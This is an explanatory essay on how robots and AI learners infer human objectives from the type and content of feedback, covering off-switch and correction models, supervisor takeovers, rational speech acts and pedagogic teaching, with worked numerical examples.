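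Jeon and colleagues propose to treat a person's choice of feedback type like any other reward-rational choice, with the types as the options. The learner then gets evidence from the type the person chose as well as from the specific feedback they gave.

### Why the signals stop being independent

When a learner multiplies the probabilities of several signals, it assumes for each one that the person had to give that type of feedback and only chose its content. This is reasonable if the machine chooses the type. If a robot requests a demonstration today and a comparison tomorrow, the person considers one type at a time, and the type reveals nothing about what they want. The assumption is also reasonable for traces that people leave without meaning to communicate, such as a carpet that nobody has walked on.

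The assumption fails when the person can choose among several types of feedback, because what the person does then depends on which types the robot can interpret. If the off switch is the only control, a press means that stopping was better than the robot's plan. If the person could also have pushed the robot, a press also means that stopping was better than pushing it.

Suppose a robot's planned path to a goal crosses lava, which carries a penalty of 4. The person can switch the robot off, which is worth 0. They can also push it onto a detour that avoids the lava, with a penalty of 1, or onto another path that still touches the lava. The learner knows these penalties but not how much the person wants the robot to reach the goal. Reaching the goal is worth 3 under objective A and 0.5 under objective B. The learner initially considers the two objectives equally likely, and every β is 1.

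The person pushes the robot onto the dry detour. A learner that ignores the type of feedback compares this push only with the other push. The dry detour is worth 2 under A and −0.5 under B, and the lava route is worth −1 under A and −3.5 under B. Both pushes lead to the goal, so the goal's value cancels out and the detour is better by 3 under both objectives. Its probability among corrections is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 0.95, under both, and the learner's belief in A stays at 0.50.

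The person also left the off switch alone, but the learner should not count this as a second signal, because the push and the unused switch belong to one decision. In the formula for the off switch, leaving it alone means letting the planned path go ahead, which has a chance of 0.27 under A and 0.03 under B. Multiplying that in would raise the probability of A to 0.90. But the person replaced the planned path with a detour, which is much easier to prefer over stopping, so the learner has to compare switching off with the detour.

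### A choice in two stages

In the model of Jeon and colleagues, the person first picks a feedback type and then picks an option within it. The second stage uses the formula from before. For the first stage, the learner needs to know what each type is worth to the person. It takes the average reward that they can expect from using it:

Vᵢ(r) = Σ P(c | r, Cᵢ) · r(ψᵢ(c))

Here Cᵢ is the choice set of type i, ψᵢ is its grounding, and the sum runs over every option c in that set. The person then chooses among the types in the same exponential way as they choose among options:

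P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ(r)) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ(r))

where the sum runs over all the available types. The probability of the signal that the learner sees is the product of the two stages:

P(c | r) = P(Cᵢ | r) · P(c | r, Cᵢ)

(The full version adds up this product over all types, which matters only if the same signal could belong to more than one.)

The new parameter, β₀, represents how reliably the person picks the better type of feedback. Each type also keeps its own β, which represents how reliably the person uses it. These are different skills, since someone may be right to correct a heavy robot arm but push it too far, or may have a steady hand but choose the wrong type of feedback.

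Here is the example again with both stages:

| Objective | Dry detour | Lava route | Average value of correcting | P(correct) | P(dry detour, given a correction) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: goal worth 3 | 2 | −1 | 1.86 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| B: goal worth 0.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −0.64 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The average value of correcting under A is 0.95 · 2 + 0.05 · (−1), or 1.86 with unrounded probabilities. Switching off is worth 0 under both objectives, so P(correct) is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.86)) under A and 1 / (1 + exp(0.64)) under B. A person with objective B would usually have switched the robot off, because under B the penalty for even the dry detour exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. The correction therefore raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.72, and the whole increase comes from the type of feedback, which is that the person corrected the robot rather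 than switching it off.

The correction changes what the robot does later, because it raises the robot's expected value for the goal from 1.75 to 2.29. If reaching the goal in another room carries a penalty of 2, the robot will now go there, whereas before the correction it would have stayed where it was.

How far the belief moves depends on β₀:

| β₀ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in A after the dry correction | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
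| Belief in A after a press of the off switch | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.004 |

β₀ works here as β does for a single choice. At 0 the type carries no information, and in the limit of very large values the learner would rule out B after a correction and A after a press.

Pressing the switch moves the learner's belief further than a correction does because it would be the bigger mistake. A person with objective A who presses the switch loses 1.86 on average, while a person with objective B who corrects the robot loses only 0.64. With β₀ at 3, one accidental press would leave the learner almost certain that the goal is hardly worth reaching.

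The first stage also assumes that people know how well they can use each type of feedback. Suppose the person's pushes are random, so that half of them end up on the lava route. Correcting is then worth only 0.5 on average under A, and a person who wants the goal will press the switch more often. With β₀ at 1, a press now lowers the probability of A to 0.30 instead of 0.17. This is sensible if the person knows that they are clumsy. But a first-time user who overrates their steering would behave differently, and the model has no separate term for people's beliefs about their own skill.

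### The gridworld experiment

Jeon and colleagues tested the model on a grid where an agent must reach a goal and avoid lava. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, one for the goal and one for the lava, and the learner must infer the weights. A simulated person can either correct the agent's path or switch it off. One learner uses only the information in the feedback itself, while the other also considers which type of feedback the person passed over.

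In one layout, every available correction goes through lava, so switching off is the best response. A learner that ignores the type of feedback concludes that stopping was better than the planned path. A learner that considers the unused corrections also concludes that stopping was better than all the other routes, and becomes more confident that lava is bad. In another layout, the lava is elsewhere and correcting is the best response, so the unused off switch shows that the person cares about the goal, as in the worked example.

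The researchers measured regret on grids that the learner had not seen. With β₀ at 0, the two learners did equally well. As β₀ rose, the learner that took account of the type increasingly outperformed the other. The paper shows the size of this advantage only as a curve.

The experiment's result is unsurprising. Jeon and colleagues generated the simulated person's choices from the same two-stage formula that the learner used to interpret them, and they gave the learner the correct β₀. A learner with an accurate model of how its evidence arises should do better than one that discards part of the evidence. The experiment shows how much a learner can gain if people choose feedback types in this way, but it did not test whether they do, because it had no human participants.

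### Misjudging how people choose the type

A robot outside a simulation would not know β₀, so Jeon and colleagues also tested learners with the wrong value. They simulated people with a true β₀ of 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5 and gave the learner values from 0 to 10, averaging over 50 randomly drawn reward functions. They measured regret and the distance between the learner's belief and the belief it would have formed with the correct β₀.

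If the person did not reason about types at all (a true β₀ of 0) and the learner assumed otherwise, the learner's belief ended up far from the correct one and its regret was high. If the person reasoned about types even moderately, the learner's belief stayed close to the correct one across a wide range of assumed values of β₀.

The lava example shows why. Suppose the person wants the goal but picks the feedback type by tossing a coin, and the learner assumes a β₀ of 3. Half the time the coin lands on the off switch, and the learner's belief in the true objective falls to 0.004, even though the coin toss is no evidence about the objective. If instead the person has a β₀ of 3 and the learner assumes 0, the learner's belief stays at 0.50, so it misses useful information but doesn't learn anything false.

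Jeon and colleagues conclude that a robot should drop the assumption if it detects that the person is poor at choosing between types, but they do not say how it would detect this. It could perhaps watch which type a person uses when it already knows what they want, though a new user has not yet provided that data.

Surprisingly, a learner with exactly the right β₀ did not always have the lowest regret. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to the effect of the true β₀ on how often the person gives each type of feedback. The way they calculate regret probably contributes too. They average over the learner's belief, as if the robot drew one objective at random from that belief and acted on it. If the correct belief in A is 0.72, a robot that acts on A 72% of the time will be wrong about 40% of the time, but a robot that always acts on A will be wrong only 28% of the time. An inflated β₀ can therefore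 lower the measured regret by making the learner overconfident. A robot that planned for the average of its belief would not benefit from overconfidence in the same way.

### Other reasons for picking a type

People often choose a control for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. For example, they may press a button because it takes less effort than correcting a heavy robot arm. Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model could include effort, and that this would be especially interesting for the meta-choice, because people may avoid a laborious type of feedback unless it is particularly informative. The simplest way to include effort is to subtract a penalty for it from the average value of each type before the person chooses.

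Habit fits into the same place in the formula. Someone who always grabs the robot's arm behaves as if correcting it carried a bonus, whatever they want the robot to do. A person also can't choose a control that is out of reach or that they have never heard of.

These explanations lead to very different conclusions from the same correction and the same press. The table uses the lava example with β₀ at 1, except in the last row:

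| What the learner assumes about the person | Belief in A after the dry correction | Belief in A after a press |
|---|---|---|
| They consider only the robot's reward | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Correcting costs them effort worth 3 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| They have a habit of correcting, worth 3 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| They can't reach the off switch | 0.50 | – |
| They pick the type at random (β₀ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

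If correcting is hard work, a person who does it anyway must want the goal quite badly, and one who presses the switch may just be tired. When someone corrects out of habit, the correction is little evidence that they want the goal, but they would need a strong reason to press the switch.

The learner can also be unsure which kinds of feedback the person could have given. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the person could reach the switch, the correction raises the probability of A only to 0.58. In a real case, the people who trained the cartoon dog could not show it the route or tell it to go to the house, so their use of treats is not evidence about whether treats were the best way to teach it.

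A robot cannot separate effort or habit from a preference about the task using one choice, but it might be able to using many choices by the same person. Effort and habit favour the same type of feedback in every task, whereas the influence of the objective changes with what is at stake. If someone pressed the off switch for trivial and serious problems alike, the robot would have good reason to suspect that they find the other controls a nuisance. Until it has such a record, a low β₀ seems safer, because a value that is too low makes the robot underuse real evidence, while one that is too high can make it treat effort or habit as evidence about the task.

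### Taking over and staying silent

In the lava example, the person always stepped in. But people who supervise a robot spend most of their time not intervening, and that can also be a choice. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the person's decision at each moment whether to take control, and treats the moments without a takeover as evidence that the robot was doing well enough.

Their model has the same two stages, with whether to intervene first and how to intervene second. It differs in what the person compares. A robot can't check every movement with its supervisor before making it, so the person has to decide based on a prediction of what the robot will do. They take over if their own action would be better than the predicted one by enough to justify the effort:

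P(takeover) = Φ(Q(own action) − Q(predicted action) − c)

Q is the expected total reward after an action, and c is the effort of taking over. If the person is unsure what the robot will do, the model averages Q over their predictions. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero, about 0.84 at 1 and about 0.16 at −1. Economists call a model that uses Φ in this way a probit model. The full version also averages over the actions that the person might prefer, with those actions predicted by the usual exponential formula.

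Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly toward a jar on the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, since less can go wrong with plastic. Suppose a learner initially thinks the person is equally likely to care a lot or a little about the jar. Taking over is better than the robot's expected action by 2 if the person cares a lot and by 0.5 if they care a little.

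| Effort of taking over (c) | P(takeover), cares a lot | P(takeover), cares a little | Belief in "a lot" after a takeover | Belief in "a lot" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

When a person can easily take over from the robot, not doing so is strong evidence that they don't mind much what it is doing, and taking over is only weak evidence that they do. When taking over is laborious, almost everyone leaves the robot alone, so the learner can infer little from that, but a takeover is very strong evidence that the person minds. The learner therefore needs some idea of how hard it is to take over before it can interpret a person's choice not to.

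MILE itself does not calculate a belief over objectives. It trains a policy, a rule that picks the robot's next action, and uses a shortcut to avoid learning a reward function. If people choose actions by the exponential formula with β at 1, the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

Q(a) − Q(a′) = ln π(a) − ln π(a′)

where π(a) is the probability that the person would take action a. A neural network that imitates the person can therefore supply everything the takeover formula needs. A second network represents what the person expects of the robot. Training adjusts both networks to predict when the person took over, and it adjusts the first to match what they did. Every silent moment contributes to the prediction of when.

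Korkmaz and Bıyık first tried the method on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and inserting a peg. After a single round of 15 episodes, it matched or outperformed the other methods for learning from takeovers. As in the gridworld, though, the supervisors were simulated and intervened according to the researchers' own model. The researchers also adjusted c to keep takeovers below 30% of the time, so its value doesn't measure anyone's effort.

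They then used a real robot arm and a human supervisor. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a wooden box, and it started with a policy that could not complete the task. After four rounds of three attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the comparison methods improved little.

A study with ten participants on the same task comes closest to testing the model of the person. Participants first watched three of the robot's attempts to learn roughly what to expect, and could then take over whenever they liked. They were in control about 30 to 40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than either a constant prediction of "no takeover" or an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds. This is some evidence that people weigh their own action against what they expect of the robot. It does not show that c captures their effort,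 because the study did not vary how hard it was to take over.

### What people react to when they take over

MILE treats a takeover as a response to the current moment. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may instead watch for a while, for instance to see whether the robot gets out of trouble by itself. In most of their experiments the robot's input also included the three previous moments, but the takeover formula has no term for waiting. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that the person predicts the robot's behaviour accurately.

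*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined when real people take over from a robot. Eight participants experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task and used it to estimate how good each situation and action was.

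People tended to take over after a stretch in which the robot's situation had stopped improving or had become worse, and this held for every participant and every task. Relative to the best available action, the robot's action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't. If people were reacting to poor actions, it should have been worse when they took over.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple rule. Progress is the value of the current situation minus its value some number of steps earlier. If progress falls below a threshold, the simulated person takes over with one probability, and otherwise with another. They fitted the rule to the human data and compared its predictions on held-out data with two alternatives:

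| Predicts a takeover when | Share of predictions that were right | Share of takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| recent progress has stalled | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| the robot's current action is poor | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| a random draw says so, at the rate of real takeovers | 0.084 | 0.084 |

Stalled progress was the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. Most stalls pass without a takeover, presumably because people are patient, distracted or hopeful. The rule did better at the coarser task of ranking learning methods. When the researchers ranked six methods by how well they worked with simulated supervisors, the stalled-progress rule gave exactly the same order as four real supervisors had. This result is encouraging, but six methods and four people provide only limited evidence.

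The comparison did not include the model from MILE, which accounts for effort and the person's expectations. The rule based on poor actions is cruder. The set-up may also have encouraged the finding. The researchers say participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the instructions used similar words, participants would have been looking for stalls from the start.

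Even so, the result shows that a learner will misread a person who is waiting if it treats every quiet moment as a separate sign of approval. In the jar example, with an effort of 1, two silent moments lower the belief that the person cares a lot from 0.50 to 0.05. If the person takes over at the third moment, that belief recovers only to 0.13, so the learner concludes that they hardly care about the jar even though they have just rescued it. If the person was giving the robot a chance to recover, the three moments are closer to a single decision, and the takeover is the part that matters.

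The stall also changes which behaviour the takeover is about. If people respond to a lack of progress, their takeover is feedback on the last stretch of the trajectory, and the action the robot was taking when they stepped in may have been fine.

People's corrections were rather poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how long it would take to reach the goal after an action, compared with the best action available. On average, it would take 1.91 times as long after demonstrations and 3.16 times as long after takeovers. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than when they began. Depending on the participant and task, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections. In the two-stage model, this is a reason to give corrections a lower β than demonstrations. Takeovers might still show when something has gone wrong, even if they are an unreliable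 guide to what should happen instead.

Some of the disagreement arose because the task could be done in more than one way, not because the person was clumsy. The robot might learn to grasp an object from the right while the person kept steering it to the left, even though both ways work. A learner that assumes one best trajectory could take the steering as evidence about the objective, although the person may have no preference between the two.

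For these reasons, the learning method in Q-OIL treats takeovers as suggestions to explore. It gives the robot a small bonus for actions the person took during a takeover. With this bonus, an ordinary learner would come to value the situations that lead to takeovers, much as the cartoon dogs paced up and down for treats. To prevent this, the method keeps two estimates of value and leaves the bonus out of the one it uses to judge future states. Without this safeguard, a learner on a 20-by-20 test grid failed to make progress toward the goal.

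A two-armed robot using the method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of trials, while the best alternative that the researchers tried never succeeded. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans, the method succeeded in 70% of trials and the best alternative in 30%. The robot learns from the person's takeover, but the method doesn't use stalled progress to infer what the person wants or why they took over when they did. The researchers use the progress rule only to simulate supervisors.

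### Systems that combine feedback types

Researchers have since built systems that learn from more types of feedback at once, but two recent ones do not model the choice of type. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features, and comparisons between such descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each type and averaged the models' outputs. One version gave more weight to models with lower uncertainty.

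An average of this kind ignores why a person gave one type of feedback rather than another. Metz and colleagues could not have learned this from their data anyway, because a program generated a full set of every type and nobody chose between them. The combination matched the best single type on one simulated walking task and did no better than the average single type on another. Metz and colleagues say that a system could adapt the type of feedback to a user's preferences, knowledge or input devices. These are good reasons to offer a choice, but they could also lead someone to pick a type without revealing anything about the task.

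In *HINT-Blimp*, Koley, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) had people guide a small robotic blimp to one of several goals by pushing it and speaking to it. The robot keeps a probability for each candidate goal and path. After a push, it raises the probability of paths that match the direction the blimp moved. After a command such as "go left", it raises the probability of goals to the left. Both kinds of cue update a single belief, as in the multiplication rule, but the robot scores each cue given its type and doesn't use whether the person pushed or spoke as evidence.

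This worked well without a model of the meta-choice. Over 300 trials, pushes and voice commands together identified the right goal 86% of the time within five cues, and most trials needed only two. It is hard to say what the type of feedback could have added. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants to send the blimp to a goal behind an obstacle, so they push it toward a different goal first and then tell it to go right. The change from pushing to speaking could mean that the person only wanted to adjust the blimp's course, or that the blimp had floated out of reach.

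## Why a person used these words and not others

When a person speaks to a robot, the sentences they chose not to use are also evidence of what they mean. Philosophers of language worked this idea out long before anyone applied it to robots. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance at tutorials. Readers will conclude that the pupil is no good at philosophy, although the teacher never mentions it. The teacher knows the pupil's work and what the reader wants to learn, so he would have

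included anything good he could say about the pupil's philosophy.

Grice calls an unstated conclusion of this kind a conversational implicature. It rests on the assumption that people cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires. The choice between two phrases for the same thing can also carry an implicature. If a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" matching the score of a song, readers will wonder why the reviewer didn't write "sang" and suspect the performance was awful.

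Grice wrote his rules as if people talked only to exchange information, and he remarked that someone would have to extend them to cover directing other people's actions. Giving a machine a task is a case of that. On his account, a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, for instance by adding "he is a fine philosopher too". The account also assumes that people are knowingly trying to achieve something together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains. The reader of the reference could conclude very little if the teacher were trying to mislead them.

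### The rational speech acts model

Cognitive scientists have turned Grice's reasoning into a calculation called the rational speech acts model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes its basic version, which has three layers. The bottom layer is an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what the words mean and treats everything that fits them as equally likely. The middle layer is a speaker, who chooses words by their effect on the literal listener. The top layer is the pragmatic listener, who hears the words and works out what the speaker probably had in mind.

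Write b for the behaviour that the person wants and u for what they say. The three layers are then

L₀(b | u) = 1 / (number of behaviours that fit u), or 0 if b does not fit

S₁(u | b) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(b | u) − cost(u)])

L₁(b | u) ∝ P(b) · S₁(u | b)

The sign ∝ means the values still have to be scaled to add up to one. The cost of an utterance is the effort of saying it, and α is the speaker's rationality parameter, like β in the general choice formula. When α is 1 and there are no costs, the speaker in the middle line picks each utterance in proportion to the probability that a literal listener would infer the intended meaning from it.

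Suppose a robot is standing beside a pool. It can stay where it is or take a dry path around the edge, and a person is equally likely to want either. The person says "avoid the water", which fits both behaviours, when they could have said "stay still", which fits only the first.

| What the person wants | Literal listener's belief after "avoid the water" | Literal listener's belief after "stay still" | Chance that the speaker says "avoid the water" | Pragmatic listener's belief after "avoid the water" |
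|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dry path | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Standing still | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

A person who wants the robot to take the dry path can truthfully say only "avoid the water." A person who wants it to stand still could also say "stay still," which is twice as likely to get the idea across, so they say "avoid the water" only a third of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "avoid the water" compares these probabilities, 1 and 1/3, and gives the dry path a probability of 3/4.

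The inference is stronger when the speaker is more careful. The dry path gets a probability of 0.83 when α is 2 and 0.94 when α is 4. It still gets about 2/3 when the speaker is very careless, because even then the speaker never says anything false.

The general choice formula of Jeon and colleagues has no such rule against falsehood, because it rates an instruction only by its average reward. If the behaviour the person wants has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and β is 1, then "avoid the water" raises the probability of the dry path only to 0.62. Someone who wants the dry path would still say "stay still" 38% of the time, which seems a poor description of a person who speaks the language.

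A listener's prior can outweigh the evidence from the speaker's words. Scontras and colleagues point out that a listener can draw the pragmatic inference correctly and still believe the other meaning is more likely. If the robot's prior made standing still three times as probable as the dry path, hearing "avoid the water" would bring the two to even odds.

The list of alternatives matters just as much. If the person could have said "take the dry path" just as easily, each behaviour would have had its own sentence. A person with either goal would then say "avoid the water" a third of the time, and the pragmatic listener would again give each goal a probability of 1/2.

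### Doing the task or teaching it

The speaker in this model picks words for their effect on a listener, but people who do a task in front of a robot may not be thinking about the robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they just try to do the task well, and pedagogic if they act to teach the objective to a robot that assumes they are literal. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

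In their example, a robot watches someone cross a garden to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person uses each surface half the time, while a pedagogic person deliberately walks on the grass. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees the person use the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3. A pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have shown it the grass if grass were allowed. If the person was only walking to the gate, not teaching, the pedagogic robot has become certain of something that may be false, whereas a literal robot that watches a teacher only draws too weak a conclusion.

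Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and the pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the two robots, and U the payoff that person and robot share. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic person. H₁ does at least as well with the literal robot as H₀ does, since that is the purpose of teaching. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so no other robot does better with a literal person. The result therefore requires that the person and the robot share a payoff, and that the robot responds as well as possible to the person it assumes. The person may be irrational in any way, as long as their attempt to teach doesn't make matters worse.

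In the garden example, the robot can later take a shortcut over the grass, which is worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden. The literal robot takes the shortcut whatever it has seen, because even a 1/3 probability that grass is allowed gives the shortcut a positive expected value. The pedagogic robot takes it only after seeing the person on the grass.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
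|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The four payoffs follow the theorem's order, with the middle two tied. A person who teaches and a robot that expects teaching do better than any other pair (bottom right corner), which supports the pedagogic assumption.

Milli and Dragan take the theorem to suggest that the literal robot is the safer choice when nobody knows which kind of person it will meet. Its worst-case payoff is higher, at 1.00 against 0.75 for the pedagogic robot, but its average payoff may not be. In the garden, the pedagogic robot has the higher average payoff when the chance of meeting a teacher exceeds one in three. The theorem ranks the payoffs of the two mismatched pairs, but a designer also has to consider how much each robot loses by misjudging the person and how often that happens.

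The stronger evidence for the literal robot comes from experiments with people. Milli and Dragan reused data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 online participants steered through small grids to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points a step, so there were eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, participants earned points only for their own route. In the pedagogic condition, the researchers told participants that another person would watch the route, learn from it and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count toward the participant's bonus. Those participants tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which is useful only for teaching.

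The robots then inferred the reward function from the routes. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when people were trying to teach. That difference was not significant, but the theory predicts that the pedagogic robot should do clearly better, as it did with simulated teachers. It failed to do better with real people even though its model of teachers used the settings that had best matched human demonstrations in earlier work.

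Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't do so consistently. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the participants in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

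A more accurate model of a person does not necessarily make it easier to infer their objective. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour. It predicted people's moves far better, but the robot's guesses about their objectives did not improve. They also prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring objectives. In their example, an ambiguous action appears in the data once from a person with the first objective and twice from people with the second. After seeing that action, the better predictor considers the objectives equally likely, while the worse one favours the second by two to one, which happens to match the data. This is partly because the example's prior treats the objectives as equally likely, although the second is twice as common in the data. With a correct prior, the better predictor would also have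 favoured the second by two to one. The warning still holds, because much of a model's predictive accuracy concerns actions that were never ambiguous.

The participants gave these demonstrations on toy grids and thought they were teaching a person. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach than robots that assume good teaching.

### Instructions and descriptions

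Despite its name, the literal robot in that study still learns about the objective from a route. It just doesn't assume that the person was trying to teach. A robot that takes words at face value is cruder, and *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) tested how much it misses.

A guide might give a mushroom picker an instruction or a description. An instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", names an action. A literal listener takes that mushroom if it is there and picks at random if it isn't. A description, such as "blue is worth −2", gives the value of one feature. It may not determine which mushroom to take now, but it applies wherever blue mushrooms grow.

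Which kind is more useful depends on how long the listener will have to manage alone. Sumers and colleagues call the number of choices that the listener will make after hearing the sentence the horizon, H. A helpful speaker rates each sentence by

U = (1/H) · (reward on the present choice) + (1 − 1/H) · (average reward on future choices)

Suppose green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or plain has no effect on value. There are nine kinds of mushroom, and every patch holds three of them. The current patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a plain red one worth 0 and a spotted blue one worth −1. For simplicity, the listener always follows the advice and picks at random when it leaves more than one option.

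| What the guide says | Present choice | Future choices | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | **0.73** | 0.85 |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.64 | **0.96** |

The instruction is best if the listener will pick only one mushroom. It works badly at later patches because two in three contain no spotted red mushroom. If the listener will visit one more patch, the guide should warn about blue mushrooms, which helps a little at the current patch and a lot at the next. If three more patches remain, the guide should talk about green mushrooms, even though the current patch has none. Sumers and colleagues found the same progression in their simulations.

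A pragmatic listener can reason backwards from an instruction to the feature values that would have made it good advice, and so learn something about mushrooms that it can use in the next patch. Sumers and colleagues compare this to inverse reward design, with the utterance as a proxy reward in words. How far to generalise depends on the speaker's horizon, which the listener usually doesn't know. But speakers with short horizons tend to instruct and those with long ones tend to describe, so the kind of sentence is evidence about the horizon. The choice between instructing and describing resembles the meta-choice between pushing a robot and switching it off, except that here the choice reveals which situations the person was thinking about.

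To test this, the researchers asked people to act as guides for tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. The guides saw only the first patch. The 99 people who passed the researchers' checks gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four, and nearly all the guides used both.

Sumers and colleagues then gave the advice to simulated listeners. They measured the average reward each listener would earn in future patches, and the regret it built up over 25 choices when it then learned by trial and error.

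| How the listener interprets the advice | Average future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes the guide cares about one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes the guide cares about four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows how many patches there are | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon from the advice | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Every pragmatic listener beat the literal one, including those that assumed a wrong horizon most of the time. Assuming four patches also worked better than assuming one, although one is the more cautious assumption about how much a guide is trying to convey. This goes against the simplest reading of Milli and Dragan, that a listener should always assume less. The two results are compatible because the literal listener here learns only what to pick, and any inference improves on that.

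The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better on future reward than the one that was given it. A person told that a tourist will visit four patches may still be thinking mainly of the patch in front of them, and a listener can infer this from their advice but not from the number of patches.

Reading instructions pragmatically raised future reward by 0.42 on average, while reading descriptions pragmatically lowered it by 0.07. The modeled speaker maximizes only the listener's reward, so it will say spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1 if the exaggeration leads to better picks. The pragmatic listener therefore discounts the stated value. But participants almost always gave the true value, even when exaggerating would have helped the tourist more, so the listener was discounting honest advice. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding to the model a preference for truth, which Grice's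 account already includes.

The participants chose their advice from drop-down menus with nine instructions and sixteen descriptions, after passing a quiz on what each feature was worth. The listener knew every option on the menus. Outside such a game, a person can say anything, so a learner has to come up with the alternatives itself.

### Language models as listeners

Language models can produce those alternatives. In *(RSA)^2* (2025), which concerns figurative language, a model reads the situation up to the point where someone speaks, then writes 50 things they might have said. The probability the model gives each sentence serves as a measure of how natural it would have been. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) reports that language models chose better clues when the researchers added the rational speech acts calculation to the prompting. The best models improved further with 32 alternatives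 instead of 10, so a longer list seems to help. The researchers judged a clue by whether another language model interpreted it correctly, which is weaker evidence than success with people.

Other researchers want the model to do the reasoning without a separate calculation. *PragReST* (2026) argues that models still struggle with meaning that speakers leave unsaid, and trains them on self-generated problems that require considering what a speaker could have said instead. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) applies Grice's ideas more directly to task specification by testing whether an agent can infer the goal behind a simulated person's instructions. Some of the instructions are unclear in ways that Grice's rules describe, for instance because they allow two interpretations.

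A good listener should also notice when the inference doesn't work for a particular speaker. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a block-building game in *When Contextual Inference Fails*. A typical instruction asks for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" next to it, without giving its height. The natural inference is that the yellow stack should also have three blocks. One speaker, Pia, leaves something out only when this kind of inference gives the right answer. The other, Lisa, leaves things out carelessly, and the inference is wrong for eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. After every attempt, the builder sees the structure the speaker meant.

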